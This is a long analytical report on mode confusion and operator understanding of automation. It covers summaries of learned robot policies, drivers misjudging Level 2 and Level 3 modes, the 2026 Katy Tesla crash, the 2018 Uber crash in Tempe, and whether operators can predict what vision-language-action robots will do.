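A learned policy has no such documents, because no engineer defined its modes. It still has a finite number of states. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a recurrent controller, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, is already a finite state machine when it runs on a computer with limited numerical precision. But even a tiny network with 15 memory values of 32 bits each could have up to 2<sup>480</sup> states, far too many for a program to search one at a time. The states also don't correspond to anything an operator has beliefs about, so an analyst could not specify which user state should go with each one.

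Researchers have therefore tried to summarize learned policies with a small number of states. One approach is to choose the states by hand. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) describes each driving situation with eleven features that people can understand, and connects the situations by maneuvers such as turning left. The resulting graph shows how often one situation leads to another. But if the vehicle reacts to something outside these features, the graph can show that its behavior varies but not why.

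*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the states in recordings of a robot at work. The method averages the policy's internal representation of its observations over short time windows, then groups similar windows. Each group becomes a "behavior", which a vision-language model labels from sample images. Arrows between behaviors show how often one followed another, and how often each led to success or failure.

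Eighteen people used these graphs or ordinary videos to study 60 runs of each of three robot tasks and decide what extra training data to collect. Their decisions were about equally good with either, but they rated the graphs as requiring 38% less effort, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph when given the option. This is good evidence that the graphs help people review past runs. The study did not test whether anyone could predict the robot's next action, which an operator needs to do in a takeover.

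The boundaries between behaviors are also uncertain. The user chooses the number of behaviors, and a different number produces a different graph. When Bauer and colleagues compared the boundaries with the moments when the gripper opened or closed, their usual settings scored only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This low score gives little reason to treat the behaviors as the policy's real modes, although it does not prove that the graphs are wrong, because gripper movements are a crude standard.

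A missing transition is a more serious problem for checking mode confusion. A graph made from recordings may lack a transition only because the robot has not made it yet, whereas a transition missing from Rushby's description of the autopilot is one the modeled design does not allow. An exhaustive search of the graph would therefore miss behavior absent from the recordings, and rare behavior is especially likely to surprise an operator.

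Another strategy is to replace the policy with one that contains a state machine. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 method in which a "student" made of explicit modes learns from a teacher. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), Pan, Luo and colleagues build a state machine for robot manipulation from demonstrations or recordings of an existing policy. Their algorithm treats two histories as the same state if they are similar enough that the robot should continue the same way after both. Each transition provides a rough action, and a second neural network corrects it.

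In one test, Pan and colleagues extracted the state machine from a large pretrained policy that completed a simulated five-stage task 90.6% of the time. The new controller completed it 96.8% of the time. If the new controller runs the robot, a display could show its current state. But because the original policy fails more often, the state machine does not accurately describe it.

Even with the new controller, knowing the state is not always enough to predict what the robot will do next. In a Lego-stacking task, the state machine had a "grasp" state with more than one possible continuation, and the correcting network determined which one the robot followed. An operator who saw "grasp" on a display could therefore still mispredict the next movement.

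These methods also have a problem similar to that of growing state spaces. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that algorithms for learning state machines typically scale poorly to many possible observations and actions, such as those of a robot with cameras. It instead proposes training a second network with a limited set of memory states to imitate the original policy. The resulting summary of the policy is small but approximate.

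An analyst could run any of these summaries alongside a model of the operator and search for disagreements, but the result would apply to the summary, not necessarily to the robot. *Differentiable Exact Learning* makes the same distinction for its proofs, which hold for the extracted controllers and carry over to the neural networks only under additional conditions. Without such conditions, an operator's model could match the summary in every reachable state and still be wrong about the robot.

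## Drivers who misjudge which driving mode is active

Drivers misjudge which driving mode is active even though the modes have names and the dashboard normally shows the current one. This happens especially in cars with several levels of automation.

The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that a single car can now offer both levels. Some Level 2 systems also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so drivers may have their hands in their lap at either level but must watch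 the road only at Level 2.

The wheel and pedals are the same in every mode. The two levels of automation look much alike from the driver's seat, because in both the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The car can leave either mode with little notice, for example when the lane markings disappear or the driver touches the brake. Airline pilots train on their aircraft's automation, but most people who collect a new car receive little or no information about its automation, and very few make an effort to read the manual, according to research cited in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, 2024).

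### Sixteen drivers in a car with two levels

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people driving on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. Conditionally automated driving is also called Level 3. All the participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead.

The study used a Volvo with a manual mode, a Level 2 mode and a Level 3 mode. Drivers pressed one button on the steering wheel for Level 2 and held down two buttons for Level 3, which was available only when the car offered it. A second driver, hidden in the back seat, simulated the Level 3 system by controlling the car, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, and drivers used one dashboard display on the way out and a different one on the way back. Each direction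 included about eight minutes at Level 3 and four requests to take over. Cameras recorded the drivers as they described their thoughts aloud, and researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Three drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They eventually noticed from the display that it was off, but did not understand why. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

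According to Kim's doctoral thesis, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), the display switched to manual without a sound when a driver pressed the brake. Adding a sound may not be enough, though. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 on-road study by Wilson and others in which drivers missed an accidental deactivation despite a sound. Those drivers often noticed from the car's speed, rather than the display, that cruise control had switched on or off, much as pilots rely on throttle movement. Relying on speed is risky for drivers because they may notice the change only when the car fails to slow down for traffic.

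Three other cases of confusion came after a takeover from Level 3. The car always switched to manual mode, but two of the three drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. Their guess was reasonable but could be dangerous, because a driver who believes Level 2 is active may not steer when the car is in manual mode. All three cases happened at the driver's first takeover request, so one experience may have been enough to correct the belief.

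Drivers could also wrongly believe they had taken over. To take control from Level 3, they had to hold down the same two buttons. The thesis describes drivers who only put their hands on the wheel or released the buttons too soon, which left the hidden driver in control. It reports 19 such failures among 15 drivers, but gives the same figures for a different error, so the count may be wrong.

This problem partly reflects the experiment's unusual rules. For safety, the researchers had told drivers not to take over from Level 3 by braking or steering. In Kim's online survey of 838 people, who could choose more than one response to a takeover request, 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel and only 34% chose pressing a button. A design that requires a button press therefore conflicts with what many drivers would do first.

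The Gothenburg study shows that people who are used to cruise control can become confused within 45 minutes of using a car with two levels of automation. It does not show how often owners become confused after months of practice. Because everyone drove the same car, it also cannot show that having several levels caused the confusion. A 2018 experiment by Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler, which Kim and colleagues cite, provides better evidence for that. Drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2.

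### Knowing the mode but not the duties

The researchers in Gothenburg had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2, but five of the 16 took them off, in 11 observed cases. In two, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if the driver was testing whether the car would steer. In the other nine, the driver let go completely.

A driver who takes their hands off the wheel at Level 2 may think that Level 3 is active, which is mode confusion. Or they may know that Level 2 is active but not that it requires their hands on the wheel, or know both and let go anyway. Kim and colleagues group all three cases under "mode confusion", but each case needs a different remedy. A clearer "Level 2" label would help only the driver who has mistaken the mode. A driver who misunderstands Level 2 needs to learn what it requires, and neither measure would stop someone who deliberately ignores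 the rule.

Plum and Shi describe a similar distinction from a 2020 paper by Kurpiers and others. "Type 1" awareness is general knowledge of the car's modes and how they work, and "Type 2" awareness is knowing which mode is active. A driver who knows how every mode works can still misread the dashboard, and a driver who correctly reads "Level 2" may not know what it means.

Drivers can misunderstand their duties when automation works well. In earlier interviews that Kim and colleagues cite, some drivers concluded that they were not responsible for driving at Level 2 because the system seemed to perform so well. Kim and colleagues also suggest that some drivers may have grown used to letting go at Level 3 and continued to do so at Level 2, even if they knew the mode had changed.

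The display may help drivers recognize which mode is active. In Gothenburg, the researchers saw four hands-off cases with a display that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel at Level 2, and seven with the other display, which used a small icon. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the display can reduce such errors, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only three cases and they did not design the study to compare the displays.

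Even drivers who know which mode is active and what it requires of them may not know which situations the system cannot handle. The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, raised this issue.

### How researchers measure mode awareness

Plum and Shi know of no standard test of drivers' mode awareness. Researchers usually infer mode awareness from what drivers say, where they look or how they behave.

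The most direct method is to ask drivers during a trip which mode is active and what they have to do in it. But the question may prompt them to check the dashboard, as Sarter and Woods reminded some pilots of the autothrottle by asking about it. Having drivers think aloud avoids this prompt, but a driver who is confidently wrong about the mode has no reason to mention it. Interviews after the drive depend on memory, and by then drivers may have worked out what happened.

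Eye tracking can show whether a driver looked at the relevant display. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at a tablet most often while control was passing to or from the automation, less often while the automation was driving, and least often during manual driving. This suggests that they had more to monitor during transitions, but it doesn't show which mode they thought was active. People can also look straight at a display and miss what it shows, as did the pilots who took minutes to notice a lost glideslope signal.

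Many studies instead treat behavior that suits the active mode as a sign of mode awareness, and unsuitable behavior as a sign of confusion. Plum and Shi argue that this is unreliable. In their example, a driver at Level 2 who answers a text message from their spouse may think that Level 3 is active, or may know it is Level 2 and decide that the message is more important. A driver with a false belief may also do the right thing by chance or because the car's interface nudges them toward it, and a driver who distrusts the automation may keep watching the road in any mode.

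| Driver's belief while Level 2 is active | Driver watches the road | Driver sends a text |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 is active (correct) | Follows the rule | Knowingly breaks the rule |
| Level 3 is active (wrong) | Acts correctly by chance, from distrust or because of a prompt | Thinks texting is allowed |

A behavior is weaker evidence of mode confusion if it is also common among drivers who know the mode. Suppose that 10 out of 100 drivers at Level 2 wrongly believe they are at Level 3, and six of those 10 take their hands off the wheel. If 18 of the other 90 also let go, confused drivers are three times as likely to do so but make up only 25% of the 24 hands-off drivers. A researcher who counted every hands-off driver as confused would be wrong about 18 of them.

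In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) show how behavior can mislead in the other direction. They tested eight professional driving assessors in real traffic jams in the Netherlands. The assessors sat in the back of a Renault behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden person drove. The researchers told them they did not have to watch the road when the simulated Level 3 system was on, and a blue screen showed when it was on.

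The assessors generally stayed attentive and ready to take over anyway. Someone who saw only this behavior might conclude that they thought they were at Level 2. They may have been cautious because they were experts briefly using an unfamiliar system. They also knew the system was simulated, so ordinary owners might behave differently.

Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures to rule out other explanations. This is sensible, since a driver who lets go of the wheel and says "the car is doing everything now" provides better evidence than one who only lets go. But Kim and colleagues had video, drivers' spoken thoughts and interviews, and still could not tell whether the drivers in the nine clear hands-off cases had mistaken the mode. Plum and Shi's article is also an argument about methods, with no new data on how often conclusions drawn from behavior are wrong.

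### Overruling one function while another stays on

Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which they work. But drivers can also be wrong about who is controlling what at Level 2, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping steering assistance, because one can stop while the other continues. In the Gothenburg Volvo, the steering assistance stopped when the car could not detect the lane markings, but the car kept controlling its speed.

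Drivers can also cause such a split themselves. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control but does not necessarily end automated steering. The driver may then control the speed while the car steers, which is called partial override. A two-state mental model, like the one in the cruise control example, does not include this combination.

Pressing the accelerator affects the automation differently in different cars. Kim compared owner's manuals from 2021 to 2023 for models from nine brands. In the Tesla, pressing the accelerator ended neither automated speed control nor automated steering. In the Hyundai and Kia, a long press ended speed control but not steering, and in the Audi and Volvo it ended both. A driver who changes cars can therefore rely on a rule that no longer applies. In some cars, the driver also has to know how long a press counts as "long".

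Kim's survey asked who would mainly control the car's speed, distance and steering after the driver intervened at Level 2. If the driver pressed the accelerator, 86% said the driver would control the speed, but respondents split almost evenly on who would steer. If the driver turned the wheel, 94% said the driver would steer, but respondents split almost evenly on who would control the speed. According to all nine manuals, the car continues to control its speed after the driver turns the wheel, yet about half of the respondents expected the driver to control it. Few seemed to notice that they were unsure, since "I don't know" made up less than 3% of answers on average.

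These numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. The survey introduced the scenarios as events that might turn the automation off, which may have encouraged people to answer "the driver". Only about a third of respondents had used lane-keeping assistance, and choosing an answer online is different from feeling the steering wheel move. Because the right answer varies between cars, the even split over who steers after the driver presses the accelerator is also not simply a mistake. It is still a problem for car designers, because whichever rule they choose, many drivers will expect the other one.

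The answers about Level 3 are more worrying. After pressing the accelerator, 59% expected the car to keep steering, and about 40% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. If pressing the accelerator also ended automated steering, nobody would be steering those drivers' cars.

Letting drivers switch steering and speed control on and off separately may reduce mode confusion. The thesis cites a 2022 simulator experiment by Eom and Lee that compared this design with an interface for moving up and down through the levels of automation. There were twice as many instances of mode confusion with the level-based interface. Separate switches make it clearer that one function can be on without the other, but drivers still have to learn how each pedal affects them.

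### The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on July 15 in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was on a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit. The street ended at an intersection where through traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight and hit the house at more than 70 mph.

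The NTSB found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classifies as a Level 2 system. Before the crash, the driver "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The NTSB did not state whether automated steering stayed on.

Some news reports went further than the preliminary findings. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) stated that the acceleration had "disabled" the system and attributed this to the NTSB. Fortune published an Associated Press story by Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, under a headline stating that a human had been steering. Both descriptions may turn out to be correct, but "overrode" could mean that the driver took over only the speed or that the whole system switched off. The 2023 Tesla manual in Kim's comparison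 does not show which, since the car in Katy was a 2025 model running Full Self-Driving.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and nobody has established that mode confusion played a part. Mode confusion would explain the crash only if the driver was wrong about which functions were active and that mistake contributed to what he did. Engadget cites a Wall Street Journal report in which he said he had turned on the system while changing the music and then "passed out". If he was unconscious when the car accelerated, a false belief about the mode would not explain why his foot was on the pedal. He could also have pressed the accelerator by mistake while knowing which mode was active.

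The car's data may show whether automated steering was still on and what the screen displayed, but they cannot directly show what the driver believed. His account is hard to treat as neutral evidence because he faces a manslaughter charge and a lawsuit from the victim's family.

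## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the operator's knowledge of the system's limits

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had switched the automation on 19 minutes earlier, and nothing suggests she was confused about the mode. But she may not have known how the automation would respond to a person in the road.

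A system's design limits are the situations engineers did not build it to handle and the responses they built it not to make. Someone who does not know these limits can read the mode correctly and still expect the wrong behavior. In Tempe, a display reading "autonomous" would have been accurate but would not have shown that the car might fail to brake.

### From detection to impact

Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. About six seconds before impact, she looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. The table shows how the software interpreted Herzberg from then on, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

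| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
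| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path using its past positions and the usual goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or a bicycle, that goal was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object each time even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. It did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until she was almost in front of it.

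At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it classified the situation as an emergency. It then began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back braking so that it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not sound an alert when the delay began.

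At the end of that second, the car was still heading for Herzberg. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown, but investigators could not tell whether it started. Vasquez had looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The NTSB's preliminary findings stated that the system "is not designed to alert the operator" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The final report corrected this, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help Vasquez.

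### The design limits that mattered

The software did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software could still predict a jaywalker's path from their speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one. An operator might therefore have seen the car handle several jaywalkers and concluded that it could handle all of them.

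The software also would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Its maximum braking was 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, and it could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could still prevent a collision after the one-second delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would only sound the alert and slow down gradually.

By the time the software recognized the emergency, immediately starting the permitted braking would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph, for an impact at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The several seconds the software lost while changing its classifications probably mattered more.

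The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on and no response from the driver. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

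This limit is especially easy to misunderstand because the Volvo systems were on when a person was driving. An operator who knew the car could brake for pedestrians in manual mode might assume it could also do so when the computer was driving.

This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. After the crash, an Uber spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that the operator's duty to intervene "absolutely includes the emergency system".

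### What Uber taught its operators

Uber's operators completed at least three weeks of training in classrooms, on a closed course and on public roads. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, they learned to "hover" over the steering wheel and brake pedal so that they could take control immediately. The second week also covered the system's limitations, but the NTSB did not list them. The table compares the training the NTSB described with each limit.

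| Design limit | Training that the NTSB described |
|---|---|
| No assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk | Practice in spotting jaywalkers, including with motorized dummies. No mention of how the software predicted their paths. |
| One-second delay before emergency braking | No specific mention |
| No hard braking to lessen an unavoidable crash | No specific mention |
| Volvo's emergency braking off under computer control | No specific mention |
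| Reliance on the operator in an emergency | Explicit instruction to watch the road, hover over the controls and intervene |

The training that the NTSB described does not establish that Vasquez knew these facts. Despite the gaps in the table, an instructor may have explained them under the general heading of "limitations", or a supervisor may have mentioned them in a daily briefing on software changes.

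Uber's changes to its training after the crash hint that operators had not known enough about the system. Its internal audit called for more operator training "to improve their overall knowledge of the vehicle and self-driving system". The new course covered the functions and limitations of both Uber's software and the Volvo systems. This is only weak evidence, because a company under investigation has reason to expand all of its training.

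Vasquez told investigators that she and other operators routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving. She also said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, and that her personal phone was in her purse. But the tablet had recorded no input from her since she switched the automation on, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB's final report does not include any statement from her about whether she had expected the car to brake for a pedestrian.

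### Did ignorance of the limits contribute?

The NTSB concluded that the operator's "knowledge of the automated driving system operation" was not a factor in the crash, because she had completed the training and understood how the system worked. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

The evidence of distraction is strong. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She was breaking a rule against using phones, and her training had taught her to expect jaywalkers. Drivers also look at their phones in ordinary cars, which they know will not steer for them, so she could have looked away without holding a false belief about the car's braking.

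Better knowledge of the system's limits could not have helped the operator much once she looked up. She began to steer about a second later, which is not unusually slow for a reaction to an unexpected hazard. Ignorance of those limits could have contributed to the crash only by affecting her earlier decision to look away.

An operator who believes that the car will brake for people has less reason to watch for them. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the automation on and spent 152 hours in autonomous mode. She had also learned that the car gave warnings. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert did not concern a danger on the road, but someone who had heard it could easily expect a similar warning before a collision.

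The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to "automation complacency". Even an operator who knows that emergency braking is off can become careless after dozens of uneventful trips. Telling operators about a limit might therefore do little to keep them watching.

The NTSB's conclusion about the operator's knowledge is therefore stronger than its published evidence. Completing a course does not show that she understood each limit, just as a qualification on the Boeing 737-300 did not show that pilots knew how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. But there is no direct evidence that she misunderstood the braking either, so ignorance of the limits is a plausible but unproven contributor. To find out whether such ignorance makes people less watchful, researchers would need to compare operators who have learned about a limit with operators who have not.

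### Was the operator the right "probable cause"?

Marc Green, a human factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but not its conclusion. In *Death By Uber 4*, he points out that the NTSB described people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation and criticized Uber for relying on one person to do it. The NTSB then named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors. Green suspects that the NTSB simply chose the human action closest in time to the crash.

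Green also considers "automation complacency" a circular explanation. He argues that investigators infer the mental state from the failure to monitor, then use it to explain the same failure. He thinks the many uneventful trips are enough to explain Vasquez's behavior. De Boer and Dekker similarly doubted that complacency explains pilots' automation surprises.

This criticism is persuasive about responsibility. Uber had months to add protections, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had to respond. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt emphasized the company's role, and the trade magazine ISHN reported his remarks under the heading "The last link of a long chain". The NTSB does not assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a verdict on who was most at fault.

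But Green goes too far in concluding that her looking away "had no effect on the outcome". The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver leaving the curve before the crash site, 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. This estimate is cautious, because the car was then 243 feet away and needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which would have left the driver about 2.7 seconds to start braking.

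Green replies that poor light, dark clothing and the dulling effect of long monitoring would have made most operators too slow. He may be right about some operators. In a police test, an officer saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but this does little to refute Green because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Green's points make it uncertain whether an attentive operator would have reacted in time, but they do not show that looking at the road would have made no difference.

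Green also argues that Vasquez had reason to expect a timely request to take over, as drivers do at Level 3. Uber, however, required operators to monitor the road constantly and intervene without waiting for an alert. If she did expect a warning, she may have misunderstood the system's limits, but Green offers no statement from her that she expected one.

### Contributing factors and Uber's changes

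The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, partly so that it could run more cars. Vasquez told investigators that this "seemed to be more a policy decision than an advancement in the technology" (Hawkins, 2019, *Serious safety lapses led to Uber’s fatal self-driving crash, new documents suggest*). Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked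 Vasquez's.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the design limits. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

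Uber also returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that chimed when the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds. These changes reduced the harm that a mistaken belief or a lapse in attention could do, even if the operators knew nothing more about the software.

### The criminal case and the duty to explain limits

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury decided what she knew about the car's braking or whether an attentive operator would have avoided the crash.

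The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety reports before testing on public roads, and that the regulators evaluate whether the companies' plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattention, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building its safety management system. None of the recommendations specifically required companies to explain design limits to operators, which is consistent with the NTSB's view that the Tempe operator's knowledge was not a factor.

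In 2025 and 2026, requirements to explain these limits varied by place and type of operator. California's testing rules require companies to train test drivers in the capabilities and limitations of their automation. Since 2023, the state has also required sellers of new cars with Level 2 automation to give buyers a separate notice describing the automation's functions and limitations. The United States has no general federal requirement to explain a system's design limits to test operators.

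Even California's rule for test drivers might not have changed what Vasquez knew. Uber's course already included "limitations", and a company can teach those without mentioning that the emergency braking is off. A more useful rule would require companies to tell operators which hazards the car may not brake for or warn them about, and to check that operators can predict what the car will do when it encounters one.

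## Whether an operator can know what a learned robot policy is trying to do

Uber's engineers had written a rule that the car would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, so Uber could have told its operators about it. The engineers of a learned policy may have no such rule to pass on. The robot's goal depends on the network's trained weights, the instruction and the latest camera images, and an operator couldn't read a goal from the weights.

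Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to produce movements. The two main designs are direct policies, which turn images and an instruction straight into actions, and two-level policies, which first write a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then act on it. The table compares both designs with what a pilot can in principle read.

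| What a pilot can read | Direct policy | Two-level policy |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode, such as altitude hold | Only that the policy is running | The current subtask |
| Target, such as 5,000 feet | The object named in the instruction, and the movements in the current action chunk | The same, plus the object or place named in the subtask |
| Armed mode, waiting for its condition | Nothing | Later steps, if the model writes out its whole plan |
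| Next transition and its trigger | Nothing | No stated trigger; a new subtask appears when the model next writes one |

The company Physical Intelligence has built both designs. Its π0 model is a direct policy, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two later systems that write subtasks. In Hi Robot, one model breaks a task into steps, taking the user's comments into account, and a second model moves the robot. In π0.5, one model does both jobs, but it updates the subtask less often than the actions. The subtask an operator reads may therefore be older than the movement they see.

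Some models write more than a subtask. The model trained for the experiments in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists every step of the task, the steps it has completed and the step it will do next. This list is the closest thing to a display of armed modes, but it doesn't include the condition for moving to the next step, whereas a pilot can learn that altitude capture begins near the selected altitude.

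A written subtask can at least expose a misunderstanding. In the two-level system of *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the planner handles differences in wording, so they never reach the model that acts. An operator who reads the planner's output could notice a misinterpreted instruction before the robot moves.

### Robots that ignore a new instruction

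The operator of a direct policy still knows what instruction they gave, which would be enough to know the robot's goal if policies always followed instructions. To test whether they do, researchers have mostly used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that recent policies average well above 90% on these tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues gave a direct policy called OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success at fetching objects barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

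Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe similar behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they gave the robot the instruction "xxx" instead of telling it to put salad dressing in a basket, it made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle of dressing, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

An operator who has just typed "tomato sauce" expects the robot to change its behavior, but it will not. In Degani and Heymann's test, this would be an augmenting state.

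These experiments do not show that policies ignore language in general. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced a test that separates "faithful" runs, in which the robot does the new task, from "biased" runs, in which it does the task it learned in that scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) used the same approach to compare two kinds of scenes in more than 26,000 simulated runs. The table shows how often each policy completed the new task.

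| Training scenes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks share one layout | 97% | 97% |
| Each task has its own layout | 0–1% | 28% |

In the second kind of scene, π0.5 did the scene's usual task 30% of the time and neither task 42% of the time. An operator would have found it harder to predict than OpenVLA-OFT, which almost always did the usual task.

Information theory offers an explanation, which the same paper credits to Lian and colleagues. Let A be the action, L the instruction and O the image. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has the image, has an upper limit:

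I(A; L | O) ≤ H(L | O)

H(L | O) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten equally likely tasks share one layout, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at the start of a run. If each layout appears with only one task, it is zero, so the policy can fit its training data perfectly without using the instruction.

The explanation fits the pattern, but an experiment did not confirm it. The researchers retrained a policy on the shared layout, with a colored square added to each image to identify the task. The square made the instruction unnecessary, yet the policy still followed an instruction that conflicted with the square 92% of the time. They suggest the policy kept using the instruction because the original network could already use instructions. A designer therefore cannot tell whether a policy will follow instructions just by checking whether the training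 images identify the task.

A robot may still act when its instruction is meaningless. In the shared layout, the policies responded to nonsense text by carrying out a default task, such as turning on the stove. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and π0 still completed the intended task in 26% of runs. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes and found that a valid new description could redirect it to another object. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot often grasped something anyway.

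*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that changing a robot's instruction can trigger movements memorized from a different task. A robot that changes its behavior after a new instruction therefore may not have understood it.

Scores on rewording tests can also mislead. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 91.2% on the language part of LIBERO-Plus. That part rewords the instruction but keeps the goal, so a robot could pass by ignoring the words and doing the scene's usual task.

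### Do written plans match the robot's actions?

Two-level policies and models that write out their reasoning give the operator more to read, but the robot may not do what the text describes. Wu and colleagues found that their model's written plans were correct on all the familiar tasks they tested, and most failures came from actions that did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

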